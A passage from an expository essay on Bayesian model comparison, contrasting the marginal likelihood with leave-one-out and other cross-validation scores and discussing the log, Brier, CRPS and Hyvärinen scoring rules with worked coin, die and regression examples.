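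Aitchison's first result depends on the model being correct. Fushiki (2005), in *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models*, shows that when the model is wrong, averaging over bootstrap estimates can predict better in large samples than averaging over the posterior.

### What the next observation teaches

The regret on a single new observation satisfies the same kind of identity as the regret on a whole data set. If $\theta^*$ is the true value,

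$$\log f(\tilde y\mid\theta^*)-\log p(\tilde y\mid x)=\log\pi(\theta^*\mid x,\tilde y)-\log\pi(\theta^*\mid x).$$

Not knowing $\theta$ lowers our log score on $\tilde y$ by the same amount that learning $\tilde y$ raises the log posterior density at the true value of $\theta$. Kuboki's *An interpretation of a candidate's formula* describes this as a connection between goodness of predictive fit and expected information about a parameter. If we average over the posterior and the new observation, the loss in score is the information we expect $\tilde y$ to add about $\theta$.

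After seven heads in ten tosses, the expected log loss on the coin's next toss is 0.637 nats. Of this, 0.597 would remain on average even if we knew the coin's bias. The other 0.040 is the information we expect the toss to give us about the bias, and it is the only part of the loss that further learning could remove.

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove that this removable part never increases, on average, as data accumulate. In smooth models with $d$ parameters, it is close to $d/(2n)$ nats for large $n$. We can see roughly why from the formula for total regret, which grows like $\frac d2\log n$. One more observation therefore adds about $\frac d2\log\frac{n+1}{n}$, or roughly $d/(2n)$. The penalty for a low prior density at the truth is the same at $n$ and at $n+1$, so it cancels in the difference.

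The table shows the prior's influence disappearing for the three analysts from earlier, who measured a quantity with true mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It gives their expected regret on the first measurement and on the 101st.

| Prior | First measurement (nats) | 101st measurement (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$ | 0.347 | 0.00493 |
| $N(0,100^2)$ | 4.105 | 0.00498 |
| $N(0.7,0.1^2)$ | 0.045 | 0.01244 |

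The first two analysts' scores per measurement start 3.76 nats apart and end 0.00005 nats apart. The gap of about 4 nats between their total scores is therefore almost irrelevant to how well either will predict the next measurement.

The third analyst's forecast was the best at the start but is the worst at the end, because the narrow prior still keeps the posterior too close to 0.7. The score of the posterior predictive therefore ranks this analyst's posterior last. The score of the prior predictive did not, so in this respect the posterior predictive score is also the better guide to estimation.

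The log score is a weak guide to $\theta$, however. In this model, an error of $\delta$ in the estimate of $\theta$ lowers the score by an average of about $\delta^2/2$ nats per forecast, which is only 0.011 for an error of 0.15. If the sample mean is exactly 1, it would take about 600 new measurements for the first analyst's lead over the third to reach two standard errors. Those measurements would determine $\theta$ to within about 0.04, and we would learn more about $\theta$ by estimating it from them directly.

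### What counts as new data?

Yao's point that prediction requires choosing what to repeat also applies to the posterior predictive. The person who planned ten tosses and the person who planned to stop at the seventh head have the same posterior, and both give probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss.

Suppose each of them forecasts a repeat of their own experiment. The first forecasts the number of heads in ten tosses, with a mean of 6.7, and gives a 19% probability to seven heads again. The second forecasts the number of tosses needed for seven heads, with a mean of 11, and gives a 14% probability to needing exactly ten again. The second also gives a 2.8% probability to needing more than 20 tosses, which can't happen in the first person's experiment.

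The choice also matters when earlier outcomes help determine later ones. Yao describes a sequence in which each observation is centred on the running mean of those before it, with only the spread unknown. To simulate a repeat of the sequence, we could keep the observed running means or recompute them from the simulated values. Both methods use the same posterior for the spread, but they produce different simulated data.

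Gelman (2024), in *Answering two questions*, distinguishes the likelihood from the *data model*. The data model gives probabilities to all the data that could occur, while the likelihood uses only the data model's values at the observed data. Inference about $\theta$ requires the prior and the likelihood, but simulating new data also requires the data model.

We also have to decide whether the new data will come from the same $\theta$. Richard Artner, whose question prompted Gelman's post, imagines a bag of three dice that show a 1 with probability 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose we draw one at random, roll it ten times and see five 1s. If we roll the same die again, the correct probability of a 1 is 0.43. If we instead put it back and draw again at random before rolling, the correct probability is 1/3, as it was before any rolls.

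If we didn't know what dice the bag contained, we would also learn something about the bag from the rolls. Gelman pictures this as a building of rooms, each full of urns. New data might come from the same urn, from another urn in the same room, or from a new room. Each possibility has its own predictive distribution, and only the one for a new room is the prior predictive.

Cross-validation has to match the kind of future data we want to predict. The parallel cross-validation paper simulates 50 groups with five observations in each. Removing one observation at a time tests how well a model predicts more data from those groups, because four observations from the same group remain. To test prediction for a new group, we have to remove a whole group at a time. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* accepts that a model may have several predictive scores, because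 it may predict well in one setting and badly in another.

### High scores from poor posteriors

An exact posterior often takes too much computation to obtain, so researchers use approximations, which they commonly compare by *test log-likelihood*. This is the average log score on data held back from fitting, and it estimates the expected log predictive density. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives constructed examples in which the approximation with the higher score is further from the exact posterior.

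They generated 100 points around a line with slope 1, with noise that grew as $x$ increased, and fitted a line assuming a constant noise variance of 1. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, and a standard approximation came very close to this posterior. They then widened the approximation, and the log score on 10,000 test points rose as it got wider. The highest-scoring version gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, so an analyst relying on it could not rule out a slope of zero.

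This happened because the model understated the noise. The variance of a forecast combines the assumed noise with the uncertainty about the line. Since the assumed noise was fixed, the forecasts could only be made wide enough by exaggerating the uncertainty about the line. Exaggerating that uncertainty improved the predictions but misrepresented what the data and model implied about the slope.

The same thing can happen without anyone widening the posterior on purpose. In another experiment, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve using SWAG, an approximation method that fits a normal distribution to the parameter values an optimiser visits. The width of that distribution depends on the optimiser's step size. Of the five step sizes they tried, the one with the best test score gave the worst approximation. Its 95% interval for the slope was −4.46 to 0.74,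 while the exact posterior's was −1.96 to −1.79.

Both of those models were wrong, but a correct model gave a similar result. Deshpande and colleagues generated ten points from a line with slope −2 and intercept −1, and assumed the right form and noise. Some widened approximations again scored higher than the exact posterior, and the 95% confidence intervals for the scores didn't overlap. Widening them further eventually lowered the score.

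This doesn't contradict Aitchison's result, which holds on average over parameters drawn from the prior, not for every data set. The true line was also an unlikely draw, since values at least as far out had only a 2.5% probability under the prior. The higher-scoring approximations seem to have put more probability near the true parameters, which made them worse approximations to the posterior but arguably better estimates of the line. The score measures how close a forecast is to the process that generates the data. It approximates closeness to the exact posterior's forecast only when that forecast is itself close to the true process.

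A high log score doesn't guarantee accurate point predictions either. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100 points from a sine wave and fitted two Gaussian processes, which are flexible models of curves. They fixed one model's noise variance at 1.6, far above the true value of 0.1, but it still recovered the wave well, with a root mean squared error of 0.355. The other model missed the wave, with an error of 0.737, but got the higher log score because it estimated its own noise level.

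More data does not always remove the disagreement either. In their last example, they generated 100,000 points around a line through the origin, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. One model could fit the true line but assumed normal noise. The other correctly assumed Laplace noise but fixed the intercept at 0.45 instead of 0. On 395,000 test points, the model with the wrong intercept had the better log score, −1.389 against −1.420, but the worse root mean squared error, 1.025 against 1.000. The model with normal noise would have been the better choice for estimating the line, despite its lower log score.

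## When do the two scores choose different models?

The log score of the prior predictive is itself a total of posterior predictive scores. By the product rule of probability, the joint density of the data equals the density of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms gives the *chain rule*:

$$\log m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

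The first term depends on the prior alone. Each later term is the log score of a posterior predictive fitted to the observations so far, so the training set grows from zero to $n-1$ observations. Leave-one-out cross-validation also sums $n$ scores, but each forecast uses $n-1$ observations.

Suppose the seven heads in our ten coin tosses all came first. Starting from a uniform prior, the forecasts for heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, and the forecasts for the three tails are then 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11. Their product is 1/1320. If the tails came first, the individual forecasts would differ but the product would still be 1/1320.

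Fong and Holmes use this indifference to order, which they prove is special to the log score, to connect the marginal likelihood with cross-validation. Hold out $p$ of the $n$ observations, train on the rest, and record the average log score per held-out observation. Do this for every possible choice of the $p$ observations, and call the overall average $S(p)$. Their theorem is

$$\log m(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S(p).$$

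Averaging the chain rule over all possible orders of the data shows why. In a random order, the observations before position $i$ are a random set of $i-1$, and the observation at position $i$ is equally likely to be any of the others. The $i$-th term therefore averages to $S(n-i+1)$. For the ten tosses, $S(10)$ is −0.693 nats because no tosses are left to train on. $S(9)$ is −0.729, and $S(1)$, the leave-one-out score per toss, is −0.706. The ten values from $S(1)$ to $S(10)$ add up to −7.19, the log marginal likelihood.

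Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, derived the same identity differently. He prefers the marginal likelihood to any single cross-validation score because it tests a hypothesis against data sets of every size. That is a good reason if we care about every size, but a forecaster who already has 1,000 observations will not need to forecast from only two.

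### Why the early forecasts matter so much

The sum weights every training set size equally. As Fong and Holmes point out, a tenth of its terms therefore come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. Models also tend to differ most on these forecasts, since the expected regret on the tenth forecast is about ten times that on the hundredth.

Leave-one-out omits these forecasts, and a vague prior has little effect on those that remain. Each leave-one-out forecast is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

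$$p(x_i\mid x_{-i})=\frac{m(x)}{m(x_{-i})}.$$

Widening an already vague prior lowers both by about the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes.

### Success on every trial

The dispute over the coin that landed heads twenty times in a row extends to any number of trials. Suppose that all $n$ trials succeed. Model A fixes the probability of success, $\theta$, at 1, and model B puts a uniform prior on $\theta$. The data have probability 1 under model A and $1/(n+1)$ under model B, so the marginal likelihood favours A by $\log(n+1)$ nats.

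In leave-one-out cross-validation, model B always trains on $n-1$ successes and gives the held-out success a probability of $n/(n+1)$. Model A's total score over the $n$ held-out successes is $n\log\frac{n+1}{n}$ higher than B's.

| Successes in a row | A's lead by marginal likelihood (nats) | A's lead by leave-one-out (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.95 |
| 38 | 3.66 | 0.99 |
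| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.9995 |

The leave-one-out lead never exceeds 1 nat, because as $n$ grows, B's loss on each forecast shrinks almost as fast as the number of forecasts rises. With 38 successes, B loses 0.026 nats on each held-out trial. Under the chain rule, B loses 0.69 nats on the first trial and 0.026 on the last, and the first four trials account for 1.61 of its total loss of 3.66 nats.

A does better on both scores, but by very different amounts. After 38 successes, the marginal likelihood turns even prior odds into odds of 39 to 1 for A. A has little advantage in forecasting the next trial, and B is safer because a single failure would give A an infinite penalty.

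We can also train B on the first $k$ successes and score its joint forecast of the rest. A's lead is then $\log\frac{n+1}{k+1}$. This lead never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) if we always train on half the data, and never exceeds 2.30 nats if we always train on a tenth. It grows without limit only if the training set becomes an ever smaller share of the data.

### A die with a hundred faces

A model with more parameters makes the contrast larger. Suppose we roll a 100-sided die and compare a model in which all faces are equally likely with a general model with a uniform prior over all sets of face probabilities. The table shows the average lead of the equal-faces model when the die is fair.

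| Rolls | Lead by marginal likelihood (nats) | Lead by leave-one-out (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 187 | 49 |
| 100,000 | 301 | 49 |

The leave-one-out lead levels off at about half a nat for each of the general model's 99 free probabilities. By then the general model has been fitted to enough rolls that it gives the faces about equal probabilities, and its forecasts are nearly the same as the other model's. The marginal likelihood still includes the general model's worse forecasts for the thousands of rolls before that point.

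If half the faces have probability 1/200 and the other half 3/200, then after 10,000 rolls the general model leads by about 1,114 nats on marginal likelihood and 1,259 on leave-one-out. Both scores choose the general model here because the simple model is clearly wrong. They choose different models when the simple model is true or nearly true.

Either model works for betting on future rolls of the fair die, but someone who wants to know whether the die is physically symmetrical has a reason to care which model was correct from the start. Symmetry explains why the faces are equally likely, whereas the general model only fits their frequencies.

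### A straight line and a vague prior

The two scores choose different models in Fong and Holmes's straight-line simulation, whereas so far they have disagreed only about how far one model beats another. The data came from a line with intercept 1 and slope 0.5, plus noise of variance 1. The candidates were polynomials of degree 0 (a constant), 1 (a straight line) and 2 (a quadratic). The table compares the log marginal likelihood with the score after training on half the data, again scaled up to 100 observations.

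| Prior variance of the slope and curvature | Degree | Log marginal likelihood | Score with half held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −158.82 | −153.21 |
| 0.1 | 1 | **−155.57** | **−149.55** |
| 0.1 | 2 | −156.12 | −149.81 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −158.82 | −153.21 |
| 10,000 | 1 | −160.81 | **−149.68** |
| 10,000 | 2 | −166.93 | −150.08 |

With a prior variance of 10,000, the marginal likelihood chooses the constant, while the score with half the data held out still chooses the line. Raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times wider, which should lower the log marginal likelihood by about log 100, or 4.6 nats, for each coefficient with that prior. It fell by 4.55 nats for the line and 9.13 for the quadratic, and stayed the same for the constant, which has no coefficient with that prior. An analyst could make the line's score fall below the constant's by any margin by widening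 the prior further.

Fong and Holmes call the half of the data that isn't held out *preparatory training*. They average the log joint density of the held-out data over many random splits, so the score still reflects some learning within the held-out half. Berger and Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor has the same form but uses only enough training data to turn an improper prior into a proper posterior. For neural networks, researchers call this kind of score the conditional marginal likelihood.

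Preparatory training keeps the vague prior from penalizing the line, but more training also weakens the evidence against an unnecessary curve. Under the vague prior, the line beats the quadratic by 6.12 nats on marginal likelihood. After scaling, its lead is 1.39 nats if we train on a tenth of the data, 0.40 if we train on half, and 0.18 if we train on nine tenths.

### Is a bounded preference a defect?

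Leave-one-out is the standard way to compare models in Stan, a popular program for Bayesian analysis, according to *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026). In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, the psychologists Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) argued that leave-one-out is defective because its preference for a true simple model is bounded. Their main example was the run of successes, where model A represents a general law such as "all ravens are black". They wanted each confirming case to increase the support for the law, and that support to grow without limit as cases accumulate.

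Leave-one-out fails the second requirement under a uniform prior, and under other priors it can also fail the first. If B's prior is Beta($a$, $b$), A's lead tends to $b$ nats as successes accumulate. With Beta(½, ½), the lead falls from 0.69 after one success towards 0.50, so further successes weaken the support for the law. With Beta(1, 5), the lead tends to 5 nats. The prior therefore affects the lead however much data there is, although people often choose leave-one-out to avoid dependence on the prior.

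They found that the simple model's lead also had a limit of 1 nat in two more examples, one with exactly half heads and half tails and the other with normal data whose mean is exactly zero. That lead gave the true simple model a weight of only 0.731. They attribute the limit to fitting both models to all but one of the observations before each prediction. This doesn't change the predictions of a model with no free parameters, but it can bring a flexible model's predictions close to those of the simple model.

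Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, replied that this tests whether leave-one-out can identify a true model, whereas it is usually used to compare predictions when none of the candidates is true. In these examples the flexible model contains the simple one, and its posterior concentrates around the simple model's value of $\theta$. They see little difference between reporting that $\theta=1/2$ fits best and reporting a flexible model that puts $\theta$ very close to 1/2. For prediction they usually prefer the flexible model, provided it passes their checks, because it is less likely to understate uncertainty.

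They also object to the weights. They recommend reporting the uncertainty in a leave-one-out comparison, but accept that this would make no difference here because every held-out score is the same. They prefer *stacking* if the analyst wants weights. Stacking chooses the mixture of models whose combined leave-one-out forecasts score best, and it gives A a weight of 1 for a run of successes of any length. They warn against trusting this result, since a process with a success rate slightly below 1 would often produce the same data. At a rate of 0.99, for example, the probability of 38 successes in a row is 68%.

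In their *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers asked whether two white swans should be enough to establish that all swans are white. They also gave a clearer example, in which 10 of 20 trials succeed and three models restrict $\theta$ to values below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. With prior probabilities that match a uniform prior on $\theta$, the middle model gets a posterior probability of 0.99, but stacking gives it a weight of zero and each outer model a weight of one half.

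This happens because holding out a success leaves nine successes and ten failures, which slightly lowers the middle model's forecast of a success, to 0.479. The two outer models give the held-out success probabilities of 0.221 and 0.776, which average to 0.498. Their mixture therefore predicts slightly better, even though both models make implausible claims about $\theta$. Stacking's proponents intended it only for prediction, as Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge, but the example shows why nobody should read its weights as beliefs about a parameter.

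They also argue that leave-one-out depends on an arbitrary distinction between estimating a parameter and comparing models. Suppose a transplanted tumour takes hold in a mouse with probability $(1/2)^k$, where $k$ is the number of genes involved. We could treat $k$ as a parameter or treat each value of $k$ as a separate model. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities either way. An analyst who averages over parameters but stacks models would get different answers depending on whether $k$ was called a parameter or a model.

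This argument is stronger than their complaint that leave-one-out uses later observations to forecast earlier ones. Doing so is harmless when the order of the observations carries no information, as in these examples, and by Fong and Holmes's theorem the marginal likelihood is itself an average over every order.

Navarro, in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, doubted that we can learn much about scientific practice from such simple examples. If one failure occurs among a huge number of successes, the marginal likelihood rejects A with certainty in favour of B, although a practical scientist might find "success is certain" much closer to the truth than a uniform prior. Gronau and Wagenmakers replied that one black swan does refute "all swans are white", and that anyone who still prefers A must have in mind a different law about almost all swans. Leave-one-out would reject A just as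 firmly, because A gives the held-out failure a probability of zero. The example is therefore a warning about the log score and badly stated models, and does not help us choose between the two scores.

Navarro also points out that both sides judge models by how well they forecast data from the same process, whereas scientists often want a theory to work in new experiments. Lee and Navarro had earlier found that four dimensions were enough to describe how similar people judged nine coloured shapes to be. Models of how people sorted the same shapes into categories did badly with those four dimensions and needed six. Neither score could reliably have revealed this from the similarity data, because the difference lay in the sorting task.

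### Why a consistent method can predict worse

A method of choosing models is *consistent* if, whenever one of the candidates is true, the probability of choosing it tends to 1 as the data grow. When a true model contains another true model, the smaller one counts as the right choice. The marginal likelihood is usually consistent, but leave-one-out often is not.

Consider a coin that may be exactly fair. One model fixes $\theta$ at 1/2 and the other has a uniform prior. Let $z$ be the number of standard errors by which the observed share of heads differs from one half. In large samples the fair model's lead is approximately

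$$\tfrac12\log\frac{2n}{\pi}-\frac{z^2}{2}\ \text{ by marginal likelihood,}\qquad 1-\frac{z^2}{2}\ \text{ by leave-one-out.}$$

If the coin is fair, $z$ has a standard normal distribution, so leave-one-out chooses the wrong model whenever $|z| > 1.41$. That happens about 16% of the time, however many tosses there are. The marginal likelihood uses a threshold that rises with $n$, so its error rate falls from about 1% after 1,000 tosses to 0.3% after 10,000.

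In *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, Shao (1993) proved that leave-one-out cross-validation is inconsistent for selecting linear regression models. He also showed that cross-validation becomes consistent if the held-out share of the data tends to 1, which he called a "somewhat shocking discovery" because it is the opposite of leaving out one observation. The run of successes gives some intuition for this result, because A's lead there could grow without limit only if the training share shrank towards zero.

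A rising threshold also makes a method slow to detect small effects. The next table shows the approximate average regret, in nats per million future tosses, of four forecasters who have seen 10,000 tosses. Two each stick to one model, and the other two each choose a model by one of the scores.

| True $\theta$ | Always fair | Always uniform prior | Chosen by marginal likelihood | Chosen by leave-one-out |
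|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.51 | 200 | 50 | 187 | 82 |
| 0.52 | 800 | 50 | 150 | 52 |

If the coin is fair, choosing by marginal likelihood gives much better forecasts than choosing by leave-one-out. If $\theta$ is 0.51, the uniform-prior model predicts better than the fair one, but marginal likelihood selects the fair model 83% of the time, compared with 28% for leave-one-out. A consistent method can therefore predict worse when it keeps choosing a simple, false model after there is enough data for the larger model to predict better. A forecaster who doesn't need to choose could also keep the larger model throughout, as Vehtari and colleagues suggest.

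No choice of threshold removes this conflict. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports Yang's 2005 theorem that, in regression, no selection method can be consistent and also achieve the best possible rate for worst-case prediction error. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar result for models that combine several simple distributions. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), using a consistent method such as the marginal likelihood can increase prediction error by a factor of order $\log n$. That factor grows slowly and applies to the worst case, so it doesn't imply worse forecasts in every problem.

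In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) traced the slowness to the early forecasts in the chain rule. They predicted the characters of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with two models, one using the previous character and the other the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits, or 28,000 nats. The larger model predicted better after that, but its total score did not catch up until about character 310,000. Between those points, a forecaster weighting the models by their marginal likelihoods would have kept relying on the worse one.

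To fix this, they put a prior on sequences of models, so that the best forecaster can change as data accumulate. They prove that this *switch distribution* is consistent under broad conditions and achieves the best worst-case rate in some problems. They measure regret added up over the whole sequence, while Yang measured error at a single sample size. They suspect that this difference explains how their result and Yang's theorem can both hold, although the two seem to contradict each other, but they have not proved it.

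### When the aim is a good approximation

Many researchers estimate parameters with models they know to be approximate. Lartillot (2023), in *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, studied how to choose among such models when reconstructing evolutionary trees. Some questions in that field are about whether a hypothesis is true, such as whether natural selection has favoured changes in a gene, and marginal likelihoods are a standard way to test them. But biologists must also choose how to model the rates at which one amino acid replaces another. They can use average rates from a large collection of proteins or estimate new ones from their own data. The average rates will fit any one data set only approximately, and new estimates are worthwhile only if there is enough data to make them accurate.

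For this second kind of choice, Lartillot found Bayes factors "unduly conservative". Cross-validation was better at finding the model that most accurately estimated the parameters of interest, and he recommends leave-one-out in particular. He reasons that a model usually has to capture the structure of the process to predict new data well, so good predictions indicate accurate estimates. The examples of high scores from poor posteriors show that this can fail. Still, the posterior predictive score was the better guide in Lartillot's problem, because the biologist wanted accurate parameter values and did not need any of the models to be true.

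## Why the logarithm, and what changes under another scoring rule?

As described so far, the marginal likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation both use the log score, but many other scoring rules are also proper. The logarithm is special for estimation because it turns products into sums. By the chain rule, the log scores of the one-step forecasts therefore add up to the same total in any order if the model treats the observations as interchangeable.

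### Three tosses in two orders

Suppose we start with a uniform prior on a coin's bias and see two heads and a tail. The table compares two orders of these flips under the log score and under squared error. Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For yes-or-no events it is called the *Brier score*, which is strictly proper. Lower scores are better.

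| Order | Forecasts of heads | Probability of the sequence | Total log score | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads, tails | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | −2.485 | 0.250 + 0.111 + 0.563 = 0.924 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −2.485 | 0.250 + 0.444 + 0.250 = 0.944 |

Both orders lead to the same posterior, Beta(3, 2), so the difference in squared error reflects nothing we learned about the coin.

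Under squared error, the order of the outcomes can even change which model wins. In our ten tosses with seven heads, a model that always forecasts 1/2 has a total squared error of 2.5. The uniform-prior model has a lower total, 2.486, if the heads all come first, but a higher one, 2.574, if the tails all come first. Under the log score, the model that always forecasts 1/2 wins in every order, with −6.93 against −7.19.

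Dependence on order is a serious defect if we want to use the total score as evidence about $\theta$. It matters less for prediction, where we can average over orders, as Jacob and colleagues suggest for their own order-dependent score. Leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error doesn't depend on order.

### What Fong and Holmes prove

Fong and Holmes prove that the log score is the only one in a certain family that gives consistent totals. They allow any loss $l(\theta, y)$, a number that measures how badly the value $\theta$ fits the observation $y$, and update beliefs by

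$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\propto \exp\Big\{-w\sum_i l(\theta,x_i)\Big\}\,\pi(\theta),$$

where $w>0$ controls how much each observation counts. With $l=-\log f(y\mid\theta)$ and $w=1$, this is Bayes' rule. They then score the next observation by

$$\log\int g\{l(\theta,\tilde y)\}\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta,$$

where $g$ is a continuous decreasing function, and add up the scores. They call $g$ *coherent* if the total always equals the score we would get by treating the whole data set as one observation, with a loss equal to the sum of the separate losses. The only coherent choice is $g(l)=\exp(-wl)$. For ordinary Bayesian inference, that makes the total the log marginal likelihood.

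The proof starts with a prior that puts all its probability on one value of $\theta$. No learning is possible, so coherence requires $g(a)g(b)=g(a+b)$ for any two losses, and only exponential functions satisfy this. The proof then uses a prior on two values of $\theta$ to show that the exponent must match the $w$ in the update.

The theorem assumes the logarithm outside the integral and the addition of scores. It derives only $g$, so it doesn't directly compare the log score with rules of another form, such as the Brier score. It also doesn't determine which loss to use or how to set $w$. Coherence matters less to a forecaster who cares about only one size of training set, and Fong and Holmes give up part of it when they recommend preparatory training. The score then depends on whether an observation falls into the training set or the test set, though still not on the order within each set.

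### Locality and the scientist's report

A scoring rule is *local* if the only part of the forecast it uses is the probability or density at the actual outcome. The log score is local, but the Brier score for three or more outcomes is not, because it adds up a squared error for every possible outcome. Suppose one person gives a football team probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for a win, a draw and a loss, and another gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the team wins, both have a log score of −0.69, but their Brier scores are 0.375 and 0.5.

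Locality matters for estimation because possible data that never occurred carry no information about $\theta$. In the earlier example, one person planned ten tosses and another planned to stop at the seventh head. Under either plan, $\theta=0.7$ beats $\theta=0.5$ by 0.82 nats on the log score. With the Brier score, applied to the number of heads in the first plan and the number of tosses in the second, $\theta=0.7$ leads by 0.28 under the first plan and 0.14 under the second.

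Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used locality to argue for the logarithm. He began from the observation that scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. He therefore treated the report itself as the decision: the scientist reports a distribution $q$ for $\theta$ and receives a utility that depends on $q$ and the true $\theta$. If this utility is strictly proper, local and smooth, it must have the form

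$$u(q,\theta)=A\log q(\theta)+B(\theta),$$

where $A$ is a positive constant and $B$ can be any function of $\theta$. The scientist can't influence $B(\theta)$, so only the log density at the truth matters. The expected gain in utility from an experiment is then $A$ times the mutual information between $\theta$ and the data, which is Lindley's measure.

The result needs more than two outcomes, as *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) notes. With only two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every scoring rule is local. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score for a single coin toss, but over several tosses the two scores still differ in how they treat order.

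We usually can't observe $\theta$ to evaluate this utility. Bernardo (1998), in *Bayesian Reference Analysis*, interprets a parameter as a limit of observable quantities, so that a belief about a coin's bias is a belief about the share of heads in an endless run of tosses. Estimation then becomes a limiting case of prediction. The logarithm also links this limit to finite data, because regret equals the rise in log density at the true $\theta$, an identity that has no equivalent under the Brier score.

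Locality is the assumption most open to doubt. The essay *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, which shares its title with Bernardo's paper, calls locality reasonable but harder to motivate than propriety. Without locality, other scoring rules fit the same decision problem. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) shows that one of them leads to a measure based on Fisher information instead of Lindley's measure.

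### Scores for a particular use

When a forecast will be used to make a known decision, we can derive a score from that decision. We take the action that would be best if the forecast were correct, and score the forecast by how well that action turns out. This score is always proper, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that every proper score arises this way from some utility function.

Suppose it costs 1 to protect a crop from frost, and frost costs 4 if the crop is unprotected. A farmer should protect it if the probability of frost exceeds 1/4. The true probability is 0.3. One forecaster says 0.24 and another says 0.6. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected log score, −0.62 against −0.79. But a farmer who trusts the first leaves the crop unprotected and loses 1.2 on average, while one who trusts the second protects it and loses 1. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Rejoinder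 to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"*, advise anyone who takes a specific decision problem seriously to use the score associated with it.

The Brier score suits a forecast with many users whose costs vary. If frost costs 1 and protection costs $c$, a user protects the crop when the forecast probability of frost exceeds $c$. When $c$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average cost that a perfect forecast would have avoided is exactly half the squared error. Weighting each $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$ gives the log loss instead. This puts enormous weight on users with $c$ near 0 or 1, whose decisions can depend on the difference between probabilities like 0.01 and 0.001, so the log loss penalizes a confident wrong forecast much more heavily than the Brier score does.

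| Probability given to what happened | Log loss (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0 | ∞ | 1 |

Suppose 38 trials succeed and the 39th fails. The model in which success is certain has an infinite log loss, but its total squared error is 1, compared with 1.57 for the model with a uniform prior. If we want to know whether success is certain, the failure shows that it is not, yet squared error still favours the refuted model. That model did do better for a forecaster who loses only a limited amount from a surprise.

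For a numerical outcome, the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, extends the Brier score. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and let $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ be 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

This score adds up the squared errors for all yes-or-no questions of the form "is the outcome at most $z$?". Lower is better, and the units are the same as the outcome's. The next table shows normal forecasts whose centre misses the outcome by one unit.

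| Standard deviation of the forecast | Log loss (nats) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 48.6 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 4,996 | 0.99 |

As the forecaster becomes more confident in a wrong prediction, the log loss grows without limit, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) never exceeds the size of the error. *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* notes that alternatives to the log score can give more stable results, though with less statistical power.

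The CRPS also rewards probability placed near the true value, which suggests an objection to locality even in estimation. Suppose a coin's manufacturer reveals that $\theta$ is 0.7. One person had spread their belief evenly from 0.71 to 0.81, and another from 0 to 1. The first has a log score of −∞ and the second a log score of 0, but the first has the better CRPS, 0.043 against 0.123 (lower is better). Someone who only needs the bias to within a few percentage points would also rank the first person higher. But the first person had ruled out the true value, and under Bayes' rule no amount of further data could have changed that. The log score is therefore better suited to a report that others will use as a prior.

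### Scores that ignore the normalising constant

Some scores, unlike the logarithmic score, also work with improper priors, such as a flat prior with density $c$ over the whole line. The constant $c$ cancels in the posterior but adds $\log c$ to the log marginal likelihood, so an analyst could give the model any logarithmic score by choosing $c$.

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid this problem with *homogeneous* scores, which stay the same when we multiply the forecast density by a constant. Their main example is the Hyvärinen score. For one numerical observation $x$ and forecast density $q$, it is

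$$S_H(x,q)=2\,\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\log q(x)+\left(\frac{d}{dx}\log q(x)\right)^2,$$

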